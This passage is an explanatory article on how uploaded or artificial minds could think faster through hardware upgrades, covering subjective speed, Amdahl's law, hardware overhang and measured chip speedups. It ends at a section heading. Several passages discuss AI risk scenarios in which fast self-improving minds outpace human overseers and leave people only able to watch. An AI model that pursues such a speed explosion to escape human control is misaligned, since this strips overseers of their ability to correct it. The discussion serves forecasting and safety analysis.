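# How an uploaded or artificial mind could speed up through hardware upgrades alone

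## What it means for a mind to speed up on better hardware

A mind that runs as a computer program thinks faster on a faster computer. An upload, for example, is a program that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. If an upload thinks at the pace of a living human and its operators copy it to a machine that runs the same program twice as fast, it will do two years' worth of thinking in every calendar year. The move doesn't change its code, memories, skills or blind spots. Moving it to an even faster machine later would speed it up again.

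Solomonoff, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), modelled what happens once artificial researchers help to make computing cheaper. Eliezer Yudkowsky recast the idea in terms of speed in a web essay, *Staring at the Singularity* (1996), and the philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), called its self-accelerating form a "speed explosion". AI risk researchers discuss it as one way a system could outpace human control, since a mind a thousand times faster than its overseers does nearly three years' thinking in one of their days.

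### The mind and the machine under it

A mind's substrate is the physical machine that runs its program, such as a human's brain or an upload's computer. Nobody can swap a brain for a faster one, but computers are replaceable, so an upload can speed up through hardware upgrades alone.

An upload, or emulation, has to reproduce more than a person's outward behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, outline a procedure of scanning a particular brain in detail, then building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They reserve the word "emulation" for a model that copies the brain's internal chain of causes, and call a model that only matches the results a "simulation". Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained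 on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none.

Why can the speed change while the mind stays the same? Sandberg and Bostrom's stricter definition makes this easy to see. Describe the brain by a state *x*, which changes from step to step by a fixed rule:

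x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

*I* stands for the inputs, such as sights and sounds, and a second rule turns the state into outputs, such as speech. A computer emulates the brain if it gives matching outputs and its update rule is the same *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The letter *t* counts steps, and the definition doesn't specify how many seconds a step takes. A machine that takes the steps twice as fast therefore runs the same mind. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for this when they write that an emulation may match the original "possibly with a speed difference".

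The brain is probably chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until two runs diverge, so the upload probably won't have exactly the thoughts that the person would have had. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that its behavior fall within the range expected of the original under the same noise. Speeding up an upload also changes its inputs. To an upload at double speed, a human visitor seems to talk at half speed. Its operators can avoid this only by giving it a virtual environment and company that run as fast as it does.

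All of this is hypothetical for humans. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have reconstructed the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains. Large clusters of graphics chips have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, though with simplified biology. But no method has yet recorded individual signals from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, and neuroscientists do not know which biological details a faithful emulation would need.

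The reasoning applies equally to artificial general intelligence (AGI), whether or not its design draws on neuroscience, because any program limited by its computer's speed will run faster on a faster computer. An AGI is an artificial system able to do about the full range of human intellectual work.

### Measuring the speed of a mind

Subjective speed, written *s*, is how much of a mind's own thinking time passes per unit of calendar time, with a human at 1. The upload in the opening case goes from s = 1 to s = 2. Speed can also be below 1, and at s = 0.01 a mind needs a hundred days to do one day's thinking. A subjective year is the amount of thinking a mind at s = 1 does in one calendar year, so a mind at a constant s = 20 does 20 subjective years of thinking in that time.

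The measure is how much thinking the program gets done, and it would be the same for a program with no experience at all. The word "subjective" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that the time must feel long to somebody.

The baseline for an upload is the natural pace of the brain it models, which neuroscientists can measure. An AGI without a biological original has no such baseline. One can compare it with a person doing the same work, but the result will vary by task. For example, the system may draft a contract in a minute and still take as long as a human to solve some puzzle about physical objects. One can still compare the program's speed on two machines. If the unchanged program does everything in half the time on the new machine, its subjective speed has doubled, whatever its original speed was.

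### Serial speed and throughput

"Twice as fast" can mean twice the serial speed or twice the throughput, and only higher serial speed helps a single mind. Serial speed is how fast one train of thought advances, where each step has to wait for the one before. Throughput is the total work a machine does per second across all the tasks or copies it is running.

Suppose each step of the upload's program advances it by one millisecond of brain time, and for now that no step can be split between processors. The operators can choose among three machines.

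| Machine | Time per step | Total steps per second | Speed of one mind | Speed of two minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 millisecond | 1,000 | s = 1 | s = 0.5 each |
| Two such processors side by side | 1 millisecond | 2,000 | s = 1 | s = 1 each |
| One processor, twice as fast | 0.5 milliseconds | 2,000 | s = 2 | s = 1 each |

Adding a second identical processor doubles a machine's throughput but doesn't speed up an upload, because each of the upload's steps needs the result of the previous one. Operators can use the second processor to run another mind, also at the original speed. A single processor that is twice as fast has the same throughput as the pair and is more flexible, because it can run one mind at double speed or alternate between two at the original speed. Serial speed is easy to trade for copies, but extra processors often can't be used to speed up one mind.

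It does not always fail, because real brains are extremely parallel. Billions of cells work at once, and a computer can divide them among its processors within a single step. Say that 0.8 of the millisecond goes on computing the cells and 0.2 on passing signals between them. Two processors halve the computing part, the step now takes 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 milliseconds, and the upload runs at about s = 1.7. A thousand processors would cut the computing almost to nothing, but the signals would still take 0.2 milliseconds, so the upload could never go beyond s = 5. (Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The figures are invented, and on a real machine the signalling part may well grow as processors multiply.)

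How much of a brain's work falls on each side of that line is disputed. The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes a society of uploads, expects the cost of running an upload to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. In effect, he assumes that an owner who pays for twice the hardware can nearly always get twice the serial speed. Today's simulations give some reason for caution. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the connections between chips, rather than raw processing power. On such a machine, chips that do more arithmetic per second may barely speed up the upload.

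### Better algorithms, more copies, greater intelligence

An upload's subjective speed can rise without new hardware if a programmer finds a more efficient way to compute how a neuron responds. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, notes that performance gets faster with either a more efficient algorithm on fixed hardware or faster hardware running fixed software. Running time alone doesn't show which of the two caused a speedup, so much of the historical record is hard to use. Brundage cites a 2013 analysis by Katja Grace of several domains, in which better algorithms contributed about 50 to 100 per cent as much to improvement as better hardware did. On those figures, hardware accounts for between half and two-thirds of the improvement, and attributing all of it to chips would overstate how much they can speed up an unchanged mind. A fair test is to time the same unmodified program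 on an old machine and a new one.

In practice, hardware and algorithmic progress speed each other up. Brundage points out that faster machines let researchers run more experiments in a given time, and so find better algorithms sooner.

Adding copies of a mind also differs from speeding it up, though the two are easy to confuse. Ten copies of an upload at s = 1 together do ten subjective years of thinking per calendar year, the same total as one copy at s = 10. An employer who needs ten thousand separate case files read may not care which arrangement it has. But if a proof takes ten subjective years of continuous thought and every step depends on the last, the single fast upload would finish it in one calendar year, while the ten slow copies would need ten unless they found some way to divide the work.

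Running a mind faster also takes a different mix of hardware from running more copies of it. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, imagines two emulated minds, Anna and Ben, with Anna running twice as fast. Anna needs about twice as much computing power as Ben but around the same amount of memory, since she has only one brain's contents to store. Two copies of Ben would need twice as much of both. Slowing a mind down likewise reduces the computing power it needs but not the memory, so going slower saves little money once storage is the main expense. Grace reports Hanson's middle estimate of the slowest speed worth running as a ten-billionth of human speed.

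Some of the older literature on speed is about the number of minds and the cost of computing. Solomonoff models the size of a partly artificial community of computer scientists and the amount of computing power a dollar buys, neither of which is the serial speed of one mind. Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument for a speed explosion, but also notes that Solomonoff discusses what one might call a "population explosion" of artificial researchers, a label that fits the equations better.

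Chalmers treats intelligence as conceptually independent of speed, so an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence. An upload of a mediocre chess player running at s = 100 is still a mediocre player, but has much more time for each move. Brundage similarly distinguishes the speed of a system's performance from its level, meaning how hard a task it can do at all.

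The distinction between speed and ability is less clear in two cases. Under a deadline, extra speed can look like extra ability, because the fast chess player can check a hundred times as many continuations before time runs out. AI developers also often use better chips to train larger networks on more data, which does increase ability, but the result is a different program from the one that ran on the old chips. Emulation offers no such easy way to increase ability. Chalmers argues that beyond a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately does not produce a more intelligent system, although emulated researchers on faster hardware might discover some other method sooner than humans would.

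### Who designs the next machine

Everything so far concerns a single move from one machine to another. The results of a series of moves depend on who designs the machines.

Suppose that human engineers at chip companies develop faster hardware for their own customers and on their own schedule, and somebody moves the mind onto it from time to time. The mind benefits from this progress but doesn't contribute to it. If the industry doubles the speed of its machines every three years, it does so whether the upload runs at s = 2 or s = 200. The first speedup may not even require a wait. If computers far more powerful than the program needs are already on sale when it arrives, its operators can run it fast, or in many copies, from the first day. Such a surplus of computing power is usually called a hardware overhang.

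If the mind designs its own upgrades, each increase in speed lets it finish the next design sooner. A chip that takes four subjective years to design takes four calendar years at s = 1 and two at s = 2. The generation time is the calendar time between putting one machine into use and putting its improved successor into use. It includes manufacture, which does not speed up just because the designer does. If manufacture takes one calendar year, the generation time in this example falls from five years to three, and it cannot fall below one year however fast the mind becomes.

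A speed explosion is a feedback loop in which faster minds design faster hardware, which makes them faster again. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965. Chalmers stresses that the two are logically independent. A thousand uploads of competent chip engineers could in principle drive a speed explosion without ever getting cleverer. AI systems could also produce an intelligence explosion on unchanged hardware if they kept finding better learning algorithms. The two would reinforce each other if they happened together, which is why writers often conflate them.

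The meaning of "speed" also varies. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) defines a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computational resources. This would include a warehouse filling up with slow machines, which is closer to an increase in throughput than in the serial speed of a mind.

Whether a mind designs its own upgrades or receives them from people also affects how much control people have. While people supply the hardware, they can decline to build the next machine or to move the mind onto it. In Hutter's scenario, software minds draw up the blueprints and increasingly capable machines carry them out, so unaccelerated humans play a smaller and smaller part and can soon only watch. Chalmers suggests designing early systems so that an intelligence explosion unfolds slowly, which would leave people some control over at least its first stages, though he calls the idea "very far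 from foolproof".

What actually happens could well fall between the two cases. Fast minds might take over part of chip design while people still run the factories, order the equipment and decide what to build. The strength of the feedback would then depend on how much of the work on each generation of chips is still done at human speed.

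## How speed adds up when others supply the upgrades

Suppose an upload starts at s = 1, chip companies double the speed of their machines every two years, and the upload's operators move it to a new machine each time. In the first two years it does two subjective years of thinking. In the next two it runs at s = 2 and does four, and the next three two-year periods add eight, sixteen and thirty-two. After ten calendar years it has done 62 subjective years, longer than most working lives, and its next machine will run it at s = 32.

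### The arithmetic of steady doubling

The operators could also upgrade continually, for instance by renting from a computing provider that swaps in faster machines all the time. Speed then climbs smoothly. If it doubles every *T* calendar years, the speed after *t* years is

s = 2^(t/T)

In any short stretch of calendar time the mind does *s* times that much thinking. Adding up all the stretches gives the area under the speed curve:

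subjective years by year t = (T / ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. For T = 2 and t = 10, the first factor is 2.885 and the second is 31, so the upload does about 89 subjective years of thinking. That is 27 more than the upload that moves every two years, although both reach s = 32 at the end of the decade, because the latter spends most of its time on somewhat outdated machines. An upload that moved every year would get about 75 subjective years, and one that moved only once, at year five, would get about 33.

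An upload speeds up much less if hardware improves more slowly. If machines get 20% faster each year, speed doubles about every 3.8 years. After ten years, the upload runs at about s = 6.2 and has done about 28 subjective years of thinking.

| Growth in machine speed | Speed after ten years | Subjective years, smooth upgrades | Subjective years, a move every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 10 |
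| 20% a year | 6.2 | 28 | 24 |
| Doubling every two years | 32 | 89 | 62 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 102 | 218 | 132 |

Over ten years, a mind whose speed doubles every two years does about three times as much thinking as one whose speed grows 20% a year. Over twenty years, it does about fourteen times as much (roughly 2,950 subjective years against 205). Any long-range claim about fast minds therefore depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, and the rates in the table are only illustrations.

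### Why steady doubling does not run away

Because the growth is exponential, the upload always does more than half of its total thinking in the latest doubling period. With T = 2, it does 46 of its 89 subjective years of thinking in the last two calendar years. But the total is finite at every date, and each doubling takes as long as the one before. A runaway would require the doubling time to shrink, which might happen if the mind helped to design the hardware.

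To the upload, hardware progress would seem to slow down. The first doubling takes 2.9 subjective years and the fifth takes 46, because the engineers still need two calendar years and the upload now gets through so much more thinking while they work. Combining the two formulas makes this exact:

s = 1 + (ln 2 / T) × subjective years so far

So speed grows linearly in the upload's subjective time, although it grows exponentially in the chip engineers' time. For T = 2, speed rises by about 0.35 with each subjective year.

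A 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argues that exponential growth is not necessarily explosive. A savings account at 1% interest, for example, grows exponentially but slowly. The post also argues that even the roughly ten-billion-fold growth in computing power over several decades has not fundamentally changed human existence. The comparison is useful as a warning about the word "exponential", but less useful as a forecast, because those computers were faster tools for people who still thought at s = 1, whereas an uploaded or artificial mind would itself think faster on upgraded hardware.

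### Starting speed

The figures so far assume that the mind starts at human speed. Its later speed and its accumulated thinking are both proportional to its starting speed. With T = 2, an upload that starts at s = 0.01 does less than one subjective year of thinking in its first decade and takes more than thirteen years to reach human speed. One that starts at s = 100 does nearly 9,000 subjective years of thinking in the same decade.

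For a given T, a faster starting speed is equivalent to a fixed number of years of upgrades. With T = 2, a mind that starts at s = 32 is already as fast as one that starts at s = 1 will be after ten years.

An upload that starts late starts on faster hardware, which can make up for much of the lost time. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999) shows that, for ordinary calculations, someone with a fixed budget and a long enough job will finish sooner by waiting and then buying a faster computer. Waiting helps if the job would take longer than T/ln 2 on today's machine, where T is the doubling time. For the paper's doubling time of 18 months, that is about 26 months. T/ln 2 also appears in the formula for subjective time. In the two-year case, an upload first run in year eight would start at s = 16, and by year ten it would have done more than half as much thinking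 as one run from the beginning.

### Hardware overhang

That late starter benefits from a hardware overhang, since fast machines already existed when the program arrived. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, contrasts this with the case in which the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, so the first systems are costly and rare.

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined how the outcome depends on whether the hardware or the software for machine intelligence arrives first. They started from a common prediction among AI researchers that computers would cheaply exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades and that the software would follow within another two. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog summary of their talk, Sandberg doubted that the software would follow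 so quickly. He noted that since 1970 hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. The missing ideas may have to come one after another, in which case 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 working for ten.

If hardware is the last thing to arrive, the first project to succeed will be using about as much computing power as it can afford. It will have little left over for extra copies or extra speed, and its mind can then speed up only as machines improve. If software arrives last, hardware will already have improved beyond what one mind needs. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and the software arrives twenty years after a given budget could first buy enough hardware for one mind. The same budget will then buy about a thousand times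 as much computing power. The operators could run a thousand copies at s = 1 or, if the program divides well enough among processors, a single copy at up to about s = 1,000.

This means, a little oddly, that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and abrupt one. Sandberg notes that the argument also applies to brain emulation, with neuroscience taking the place of software.

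Sandberg later tried to quantify the emulation case in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). He generated 100,000 random scenarios for when sufficient hardware, brain scanning and neuroscience would each arrive, then calculated how many emulations a million dollars could run at human speed when the last of the three arrived. If hardware comes last, the number is between 0.001 and 1, because the model gives projects budgets of between a million and a billion dollars and such a project can only just afford one emulation. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, the densest cluster of scenarios has fewer than a thousand emulations per million dollars, but a long tail extends into the billions and beyond. Sandberg adds that a large hardware surplus may also allow very fast emulations, up to the limit set by the brain's parallelism.

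The model illustrates the argument, but it is weak evidence about the real odds. Sandberg calls it largely a combination of his own guesses. Hardware came last in 56% of his scenarios, but in only 32% when he fitted the model to a different historical record of computing costs.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post, gives reasons to expect a slow start. It estimates that one upload running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a data-center processor, mostly to hold the state of the brain's synapses in memory. Its author prepared the estimates with help from an AI model. At 20,000 chips per upload, the post's projected world stock of AI chips at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 uploads, and 1% of that stock could run 50. The world as a whole would therefore have some hardware overhang, but any single owner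 would have little.

But the estimate depends on how much biological detail an upload needs, which nobody knows. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cite an earlier range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) for a human brain. The top of that range is about fifty doublings above the bottom, which would take a century at one doubling every two years. The uncertainty about where an upload would start is therefore far larger than the gain from a decade of upgrades.

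For an AGI built with today's methods, the overhang could come from training. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so developers have a great deal of hardware to spare when training ends. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that developers could use the same resources to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Fortune (2026) reported that he expects computing clusters of the necessary size by about 2027. Amodei's company builds such systems, and his forecast concerns a model more capable than those it had at the time.

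An AGI could also start out slow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers the objection that the first sufficiently advanced AI might think slowly even though it already uses a large share of the world's available computing power. He can't rule this out if a large organization builds the system on huge amounts of hardware from the start. But he doubts that a slow start would guarantee people much time to react, because a program with inefficient algorithms has more to gain from improving them.

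### Waiting on the outside world

Amodei adds that his fast AI may have to wait for the physical world, or the software it interacts with, to respond. Amdahl's law, which caps the gain from extra processors, also covers this kind of limit. Gene Amdahl argued against relying on machines with many processors in his 1967 paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. He estimated that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs managed data. A specialized machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size, and the work seemed to need to be done in sequence. Extra processors could therefore raise a machine's output no more than five to seven times.

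Amdahl made the argument in words, and engineers now write it as a formula. If a fraction *w* of a job stays at its old speed and the rest becomes *k* times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

For a fast mind that has to wait for something outside its computer, *w* is the share of the job that a human would spend waiting. Suppose a job takes a human chemist ten hours, nine of them thinking and one waiting for an instrument to analyze a sample, so *w* is 0.1. An upload of the chemist at s = 32 does the thinking in about 17 minutes, but the instrument still takes an hour. The whole job takes 1.28 hours, so thinking 32 times faster makes it only about 7.8 times faster. At s = 1,000 the job would be 9.9 times faster, and no thinking speed could make it more than ten times faster.

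Waits also limit how much work the upload finishes over a decade. If it spends all ten years on jobs like the chemist's, one after another, while its speed doubles every two years, it does 89 subjective years of thinking, provided it keeps thinking during the waits. But it finishes only as many jobs as a human would in about 41 years. If its speed instead grows by 20% a year, it finishes about 23 human-years of work in 28 subjective years, so the waits hold back a slowly accelerating mind much less. Over twenty years of two-year doublings, it finishes about 134 human-years of work in 2,950 subjective years. By then, finished work grows almost linearly, by at most ten human-years per calendar year.

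Much of this depends on the mix of thinking and waiting staying the same. A fast mind could work on a second problem while the instrument runs, which would raise its total output but finish neither problem sooner. It could also choose jobs that need much more thought for each measurement. If an upload at s = 32 found enough of these jobs to spend only a tenth of its calendar time waiting, it would do about 29 times as much work as a human.

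### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula for subjective time only adds up speeds. Describing what would happen to an actual mind requires several further assumptions.

- The program moves unchanged. The new machine has to run the old code and produce the same behavior. If programmers must rewrite the code to get the benefit, some of the speedup belongs to them and not to the hardware.

- The upgrade raises serial speed. A machine with twice as many processors may do little for one mind. Yudkowsky thought in 2013 that even new chip factories had not raised serial speeds very much since 2004, and he no longer expected faster hardware to be a key driver of an intelligence explosion.

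- The cost and power needed for each mind stay affordable. In most of Sandberg's scenarios the first emulation uses significantly more energy than a living brain, and in some it would use more than the world's current electricity production. A faster machine is no help to a mind whose owner can't pay to run it.

- The mind gets the new machine. Its owner might prefer to run more copies at the old speed, or give the hardware to a newer and better program. An upload of average ability could easily end up on old equipment while the industry races ahead.

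- Hardware keeps improving at the assumed rate. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad stresses that past improvements took increasing amounts of design effort. A constant *T* therefore assumes that other people will keep increasing their effort, or find easier ways to make progress.

- The world can supply what a faster mind needs, such as data, equipment and replies from people. If it can't, the mind still thinks as fast as the formula predicts but finishes less. Amodei concedes in an earlier essay that even a "country of geniuses" would run into practical limits on building hardware and conducting biological experiments. Yudkowsky suggests that the limits vary by field: astronomers who thought twice as fast might only be twice as frustrated about telescope time, while mathematicians have little to wait for except their own thoughts.

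## How much faster unchanged programs run on newer machines

The two-year doubling in the worked examples was only an illustration. Evidence about real growth rates comes from hardware records and timing tests. Hardware records give the transistor count, clock speed and arithmetic operations per second of each generation of chips. They cover sixty years and include the latest AI chips, but much of the data describes a machine's best possible performance. In a timing test, somebody runs the same old program on an old machine and a new one. These tests are rare and each covers only a few programs, but they measure how much faster existing software runs, which is what matters to an upload.

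### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law concerns how many transistors, the tiny switches that make up a processor, fit on a chip. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on an integrated circuit would double every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to about two years. Chipmakers kept roughly to that pace for decades, though doing so took more and more research.

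More transistors don't by themselves make a program run faster. The link to speed was Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor *k* and lower its voltage by the same factor. The transistor now takes up 1/*k*² of the area, so *k*² times as many fit on a chip of the same size. It can also switch *k* times as fast. The power it draws while switching is roughly

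power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where capacitance is the amount of charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt. Capacitance and voltage both fall by a factor *k*, and frequency rises by *k*, so each transistor draws 1/*k*² as much power as before. As there are *k*² times as many of them, the chip gives off the same heat overall. With *k* = 1.4, about one generation of chips, the manufacturer gets twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, for the same power. Old programs sped up with every generation, and nobody had to rewrite them.

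Shrinking transistors stopped bringing large increases in clock speed in the mid-2000s because the supply voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and the leak grows steeply as designers lower the voltage at which it turns on. If the supply voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks, each transistor draws as much power as before, and a chip with twice as many of them gives off twice the heat. Fans could already barely cool existing chips, so manufacturers nearly stopped raising clock speed, the number of ticks per second that pace a processor's work. They used the extra transistors to add cores, which are complete processors on the same chip.

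A typical fast PC processor ran at 33 MHz in 1989, and Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 3,800 MHz in 2004, a rise of about 37% a year. By 2023 the fastest desktop chips could reach about 6,000 MHz in short bursts, a rise of only 2 to 3% a year.

Processors also do more per tick than they used to, such as by starting several instructions at once or predicting which instructions the program will need next. Single-thread speed, the rate at which one core works through one sequence of instructions, has therefore risen faster than clock speed. In their standard textbook on computer architecture, John Hennessy and David Patterson estimate that it grew about 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% from 2003 to 2011 and 12% from 2011 to 2015. They estimated only about 3.5% a year for the next few years, though Intel's desktop designs barely changed in that period and competition has since increased.

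Moore's law says that transistor counts double every two years, which is growth of 41% a year. Single-thread speed grew faster than that until about 2003 and has grown much more slowly since, even though transistor counts kept rising. Moore's law is therefore poor evidence that one mind would keep doubling its speed.

### What newer AI chips do faster

An upload or an AGI would probably run on AI chips, which do enormous numbers of operations in parallel. The headline performance of these chips has improved much faster than single-thread speed. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI development, finds that 16-bit arithmetic performance per chip has grown by 36% a year. The rate depends a good deal on which kind of operation is counted. Epoch AI has also estimated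 that raw operations per second grow by only about 20% a year, with further gains from circuits specialized for matrix arithmetic and from shorter number formats.

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second, has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates from 47 chips that it doubles every four years. Bandwidth has grown faster in the latest chips. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing, reports an 11-fold increase between Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and its Rubin, which began shipping in 2026. That is about 49% a year. But Rubin joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, so part of the gain comes from a bigger device.

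There is less data on the connections between chips. The news site Aigazine reports that over twenty years the bandwidth of these connections grew about 30-fold, while memory bandwidth grew 100-fold and computing performance 60,000-fold. Wing gives the same figures for memory and computing, but quite possibly from the same original source, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

| Measure | Approximate growth | Doubling time | Effect on one unchanged train of thought |
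|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic per chip | 36% a year | 2.3 years | Faster only if each step divides into many parallel parts |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 19% a year in Epoch's data; 49% from A100 to Rubin | 4 years; 1.7 years | Faster if memory is the bottleneck |
| Bandwidth between chips | 19% a year | 4 years | Faster if the program sends a lot of data between chips |
| Energy efficiency | 40% a year | 2.1 years | None directly; more copies per watt |
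| Performance per dollar | 49% a year | 1.7 years | None directly; more copies per dollar |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 150% a year | 9 months | None; more copies in total |

The energy figure comes from Rahman (2024), *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. Energy efficiency can affect speed indirectly, because heat stopped clock speeds from rising, but so far designers have mostly used the saved energy to add more parallel arithmetic. The figures for performance per dollar and total sales come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026.

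Performance per dollar is probably the easiest of these measures to mistake for the speed of a mind. If it kept growing by 49% a year for ten years, an upload's owner could buy about 54 times as much computing power for the same money. That power could run about 54 copies at the old speed, one much faster copy or something in between, and the price alone doesn't show which.

Performance per dollar also improves less steadily than the average suggests. Epoch AI finds that it rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Blackwell's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what Nvidia's P100 did at its 2016 launch and delivers about 200 times the performance. The performance figures are peaks from manufacturers' specifications, and Epoch warns that actual performance per dollar can differ substantially depending on the software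 and the task.

An unchanged program also misses the gains from shorter number formats, because it keeps its old format. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* explains that formats with more bits are more precise but take more storage and computing to process, and that developers have been moving to formats with fewer bits on chips built for them. Epoch's price measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip gets no credit for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Wing's comparison of the A100 with Rubin counts low-precision arithmetic, which rose at least 56-fold. An upload could probably use some of that increase if engineers converted it to shorter numbers, but this would change the rounding at every step, and someone would have to check that the result still behaved like the same person.

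The fastest-growing figures are totals across all chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped grows 4- to 4.5-fold a year, far faster than the bandwidth of any one chip, mainly because manufacturers ship so many more chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These totals help estimate how many minds the world's hardware could run, but they don't measure the speed of a single mind.

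### How much faster the same code runs

The cleanest timing test used software for linear programming, a standard method for finding, say, the cheapest delivery plan that meets every customer's order. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran version 7 of the commercial solver CPLEX, released in 2000, on a machine with an 870 MHz Pentium III processor from around that time and on one with an Intel i7-9700K, released in 2018. On 33 problems, the newer machine was 21 times faster on average.

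The second test used a different CPLEX method for planning flows through a network. Koch and colleagues had good reason to think its code had not changed much in two decades, because versions 7 and 12 took exactly the same number of steps on every problem. The two versions also ran equally fast on the same machine, so any difference between machines had to come from the hardware. Across 16 problems, the new machine was about 20 times faster.

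A 20-fold speedup over 18 to 20 years is 16% to 18% a year, or a doubling every 4.2 to 4.6 years. Doubling every two years for twenty years would have given a factor of about 1,000. If the new processor ran at its maximum of about 4,700 MHz, higher clock speed accounts for a factor of 5.4, and faster memory and more work per clock cycle account for the remaining factor of nearly four.

The speedup varied widely around the average. In the first test it ranged from 16 to 47 depending on the problem, and in the second from about 15 to more than 45. It also depended on what else the machine was doing. When Koch and colleagues loaded the new machine with a memory-intensive benchmark across its cores, the network program ran only half as fast, and its smallest speedup dropped to seven. An owner who filled every core with copies of an upload would get the most thinking per chip, but each copy might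 run much more slowly than it would alone.

Koch and colleagues explain which hardware improvements speed up old code. Higher clock speeds and faster memory do so without any changes to the program. Better handling of instructions helps somewhat, but programmers have to recompile the code (translate it afresh into machine instructions) to get the full benefit. New types of instruction require at least recompiling. Extra cores do almost nothing until somebody substantially redesigns the algorithm. Graphics chips, whose descendants now do most AI computing, had not helped the leading solvers as of 2020, because they suit dense blocks of arithmetic and these solvers work mostly on tables filled largely with zeros.

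An upload's program would have one advantage, because a brain's cells already work in parallel and engineers would presumably write the program for parallel chips from the start. They could also recompile it without changing the mind, as long as the update rule stayed the same. But the program would still depend on the layout of its original machine, so it might not suit a new one with a different balance of arithmetic, memory and connections.

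Chess engines provide a longer series, because they report how many positions they examine per second. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 forum post, collects these speeds for Stockfish 8 on PC processors going back to 1989. The last column below divides each speed by the number of cores.

| Processor | Year | Positions per second | Positions per second per core |
|---|---|---|---|
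| 386DX, 33 MHz | 1989 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1995 | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 1999 | 127,000 | 127,000 |
| Athlon 64 3500+, 2,200 MHz | 2004 | 721,000 | 721,000 |
| AMD 5950X | 2021 | 71,485,000 | about 4,500,000 |

Speed grew by about 62% a year from 1989 to 1999. From 2004 to 2021 it grew by about 31% a year for the whole processor but only 11% for each core. The 2021 processor has sixteen cores, and its score almost certainly uses all of them. A chess engine can divide its search among cores, so it benefits from the full increase. A program that can't divide its work speeds up by closer to 11% a year. That figure may be as high as 13%, because one core can run faster when the other fifteen are idle.

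These figures are rougher than the solver times. The post takes several from benchmark results other people put online, and someone had to recompile Stockfish with a reduced set of instructions for the oldest machines. Its author allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years. The 20-fold jump between 1995 and 1999 looks too large for hardware alone. But even with an error of a factor of three, growth in the 1990s would still be above 40% a year.

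Hardware speedups for solvers also slowed after the early 2000s. Koch and colleagues cite earlier work by Robert Bixby and others, who concluded that machines had become about a thousand times faster at linear programming between 1987 and 2001, or about 64% faster each year. Over the following two decades, newer machines ran the unchanged solver only 16 to 18% faster each year.

### How much of the progress comes from software

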